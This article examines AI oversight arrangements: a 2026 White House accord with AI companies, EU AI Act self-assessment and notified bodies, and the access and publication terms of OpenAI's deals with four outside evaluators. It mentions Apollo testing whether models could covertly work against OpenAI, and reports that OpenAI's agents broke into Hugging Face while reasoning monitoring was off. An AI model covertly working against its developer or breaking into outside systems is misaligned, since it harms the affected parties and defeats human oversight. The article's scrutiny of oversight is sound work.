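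In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator will see.

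### Self-assessment and notified bodies

In the EU, providers will check most high-risk systems themselves. A company that sells hiring software, for example, will test it, write the documentation and declare that it complies with the law. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment.

The provider also makes the first decision about whether the duties apply. It can treat a listed system as not high-risk if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. Whether a part counts as a safety component depends on the purpose the provider gives it. The Commission's draft guidelines would limit this freedom somewhat, because a provider that advertises high-risk uses couldn't avoid the duties by banning those uses in the small print.

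A provider that claims the exemption for a narrow task must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Brussels Times reports that negotiators restored the registration duty in the final compromise. Outsiders will be able to see who claims the exemption, which they can't do under New York City's hiring law.

For some products, the checker is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale. It is often a private testing company. Many medical devices can't legally be sold in the EU without a notified body's certificate. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient, although the authority can withdraw its designation.

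The 2026 regulation lets bodies already designated under other product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months under certain conditions. This reduces the risk of a queue, but these bodies may know much less about machine learning than about the products they usually assess, such as lifts. The regulation also confirms that high-risk AI doesn't automatically need assessment by a notified body. Makers can still rely on published standards if the law covering their product allows it.

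### The evaluators inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. thezvi gives the terms in more detail.

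| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
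| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more access than outside evaluators usually get, but in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

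Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

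Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off during a test. This would matter because OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI wouldn't confirm the employee's account and Apollo found no record of the shutdown, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A careful reader could treat that as a warning, but couldn't tell how serious it was.

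These terms still seem better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

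Thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the ones in its published framework. Under the terms made public so far, an evaluator who finds something alarming at OpenAI can report it but can't stop a release. A notified body, by contrast, can keep a medical device off the European market by refusing a certificate.
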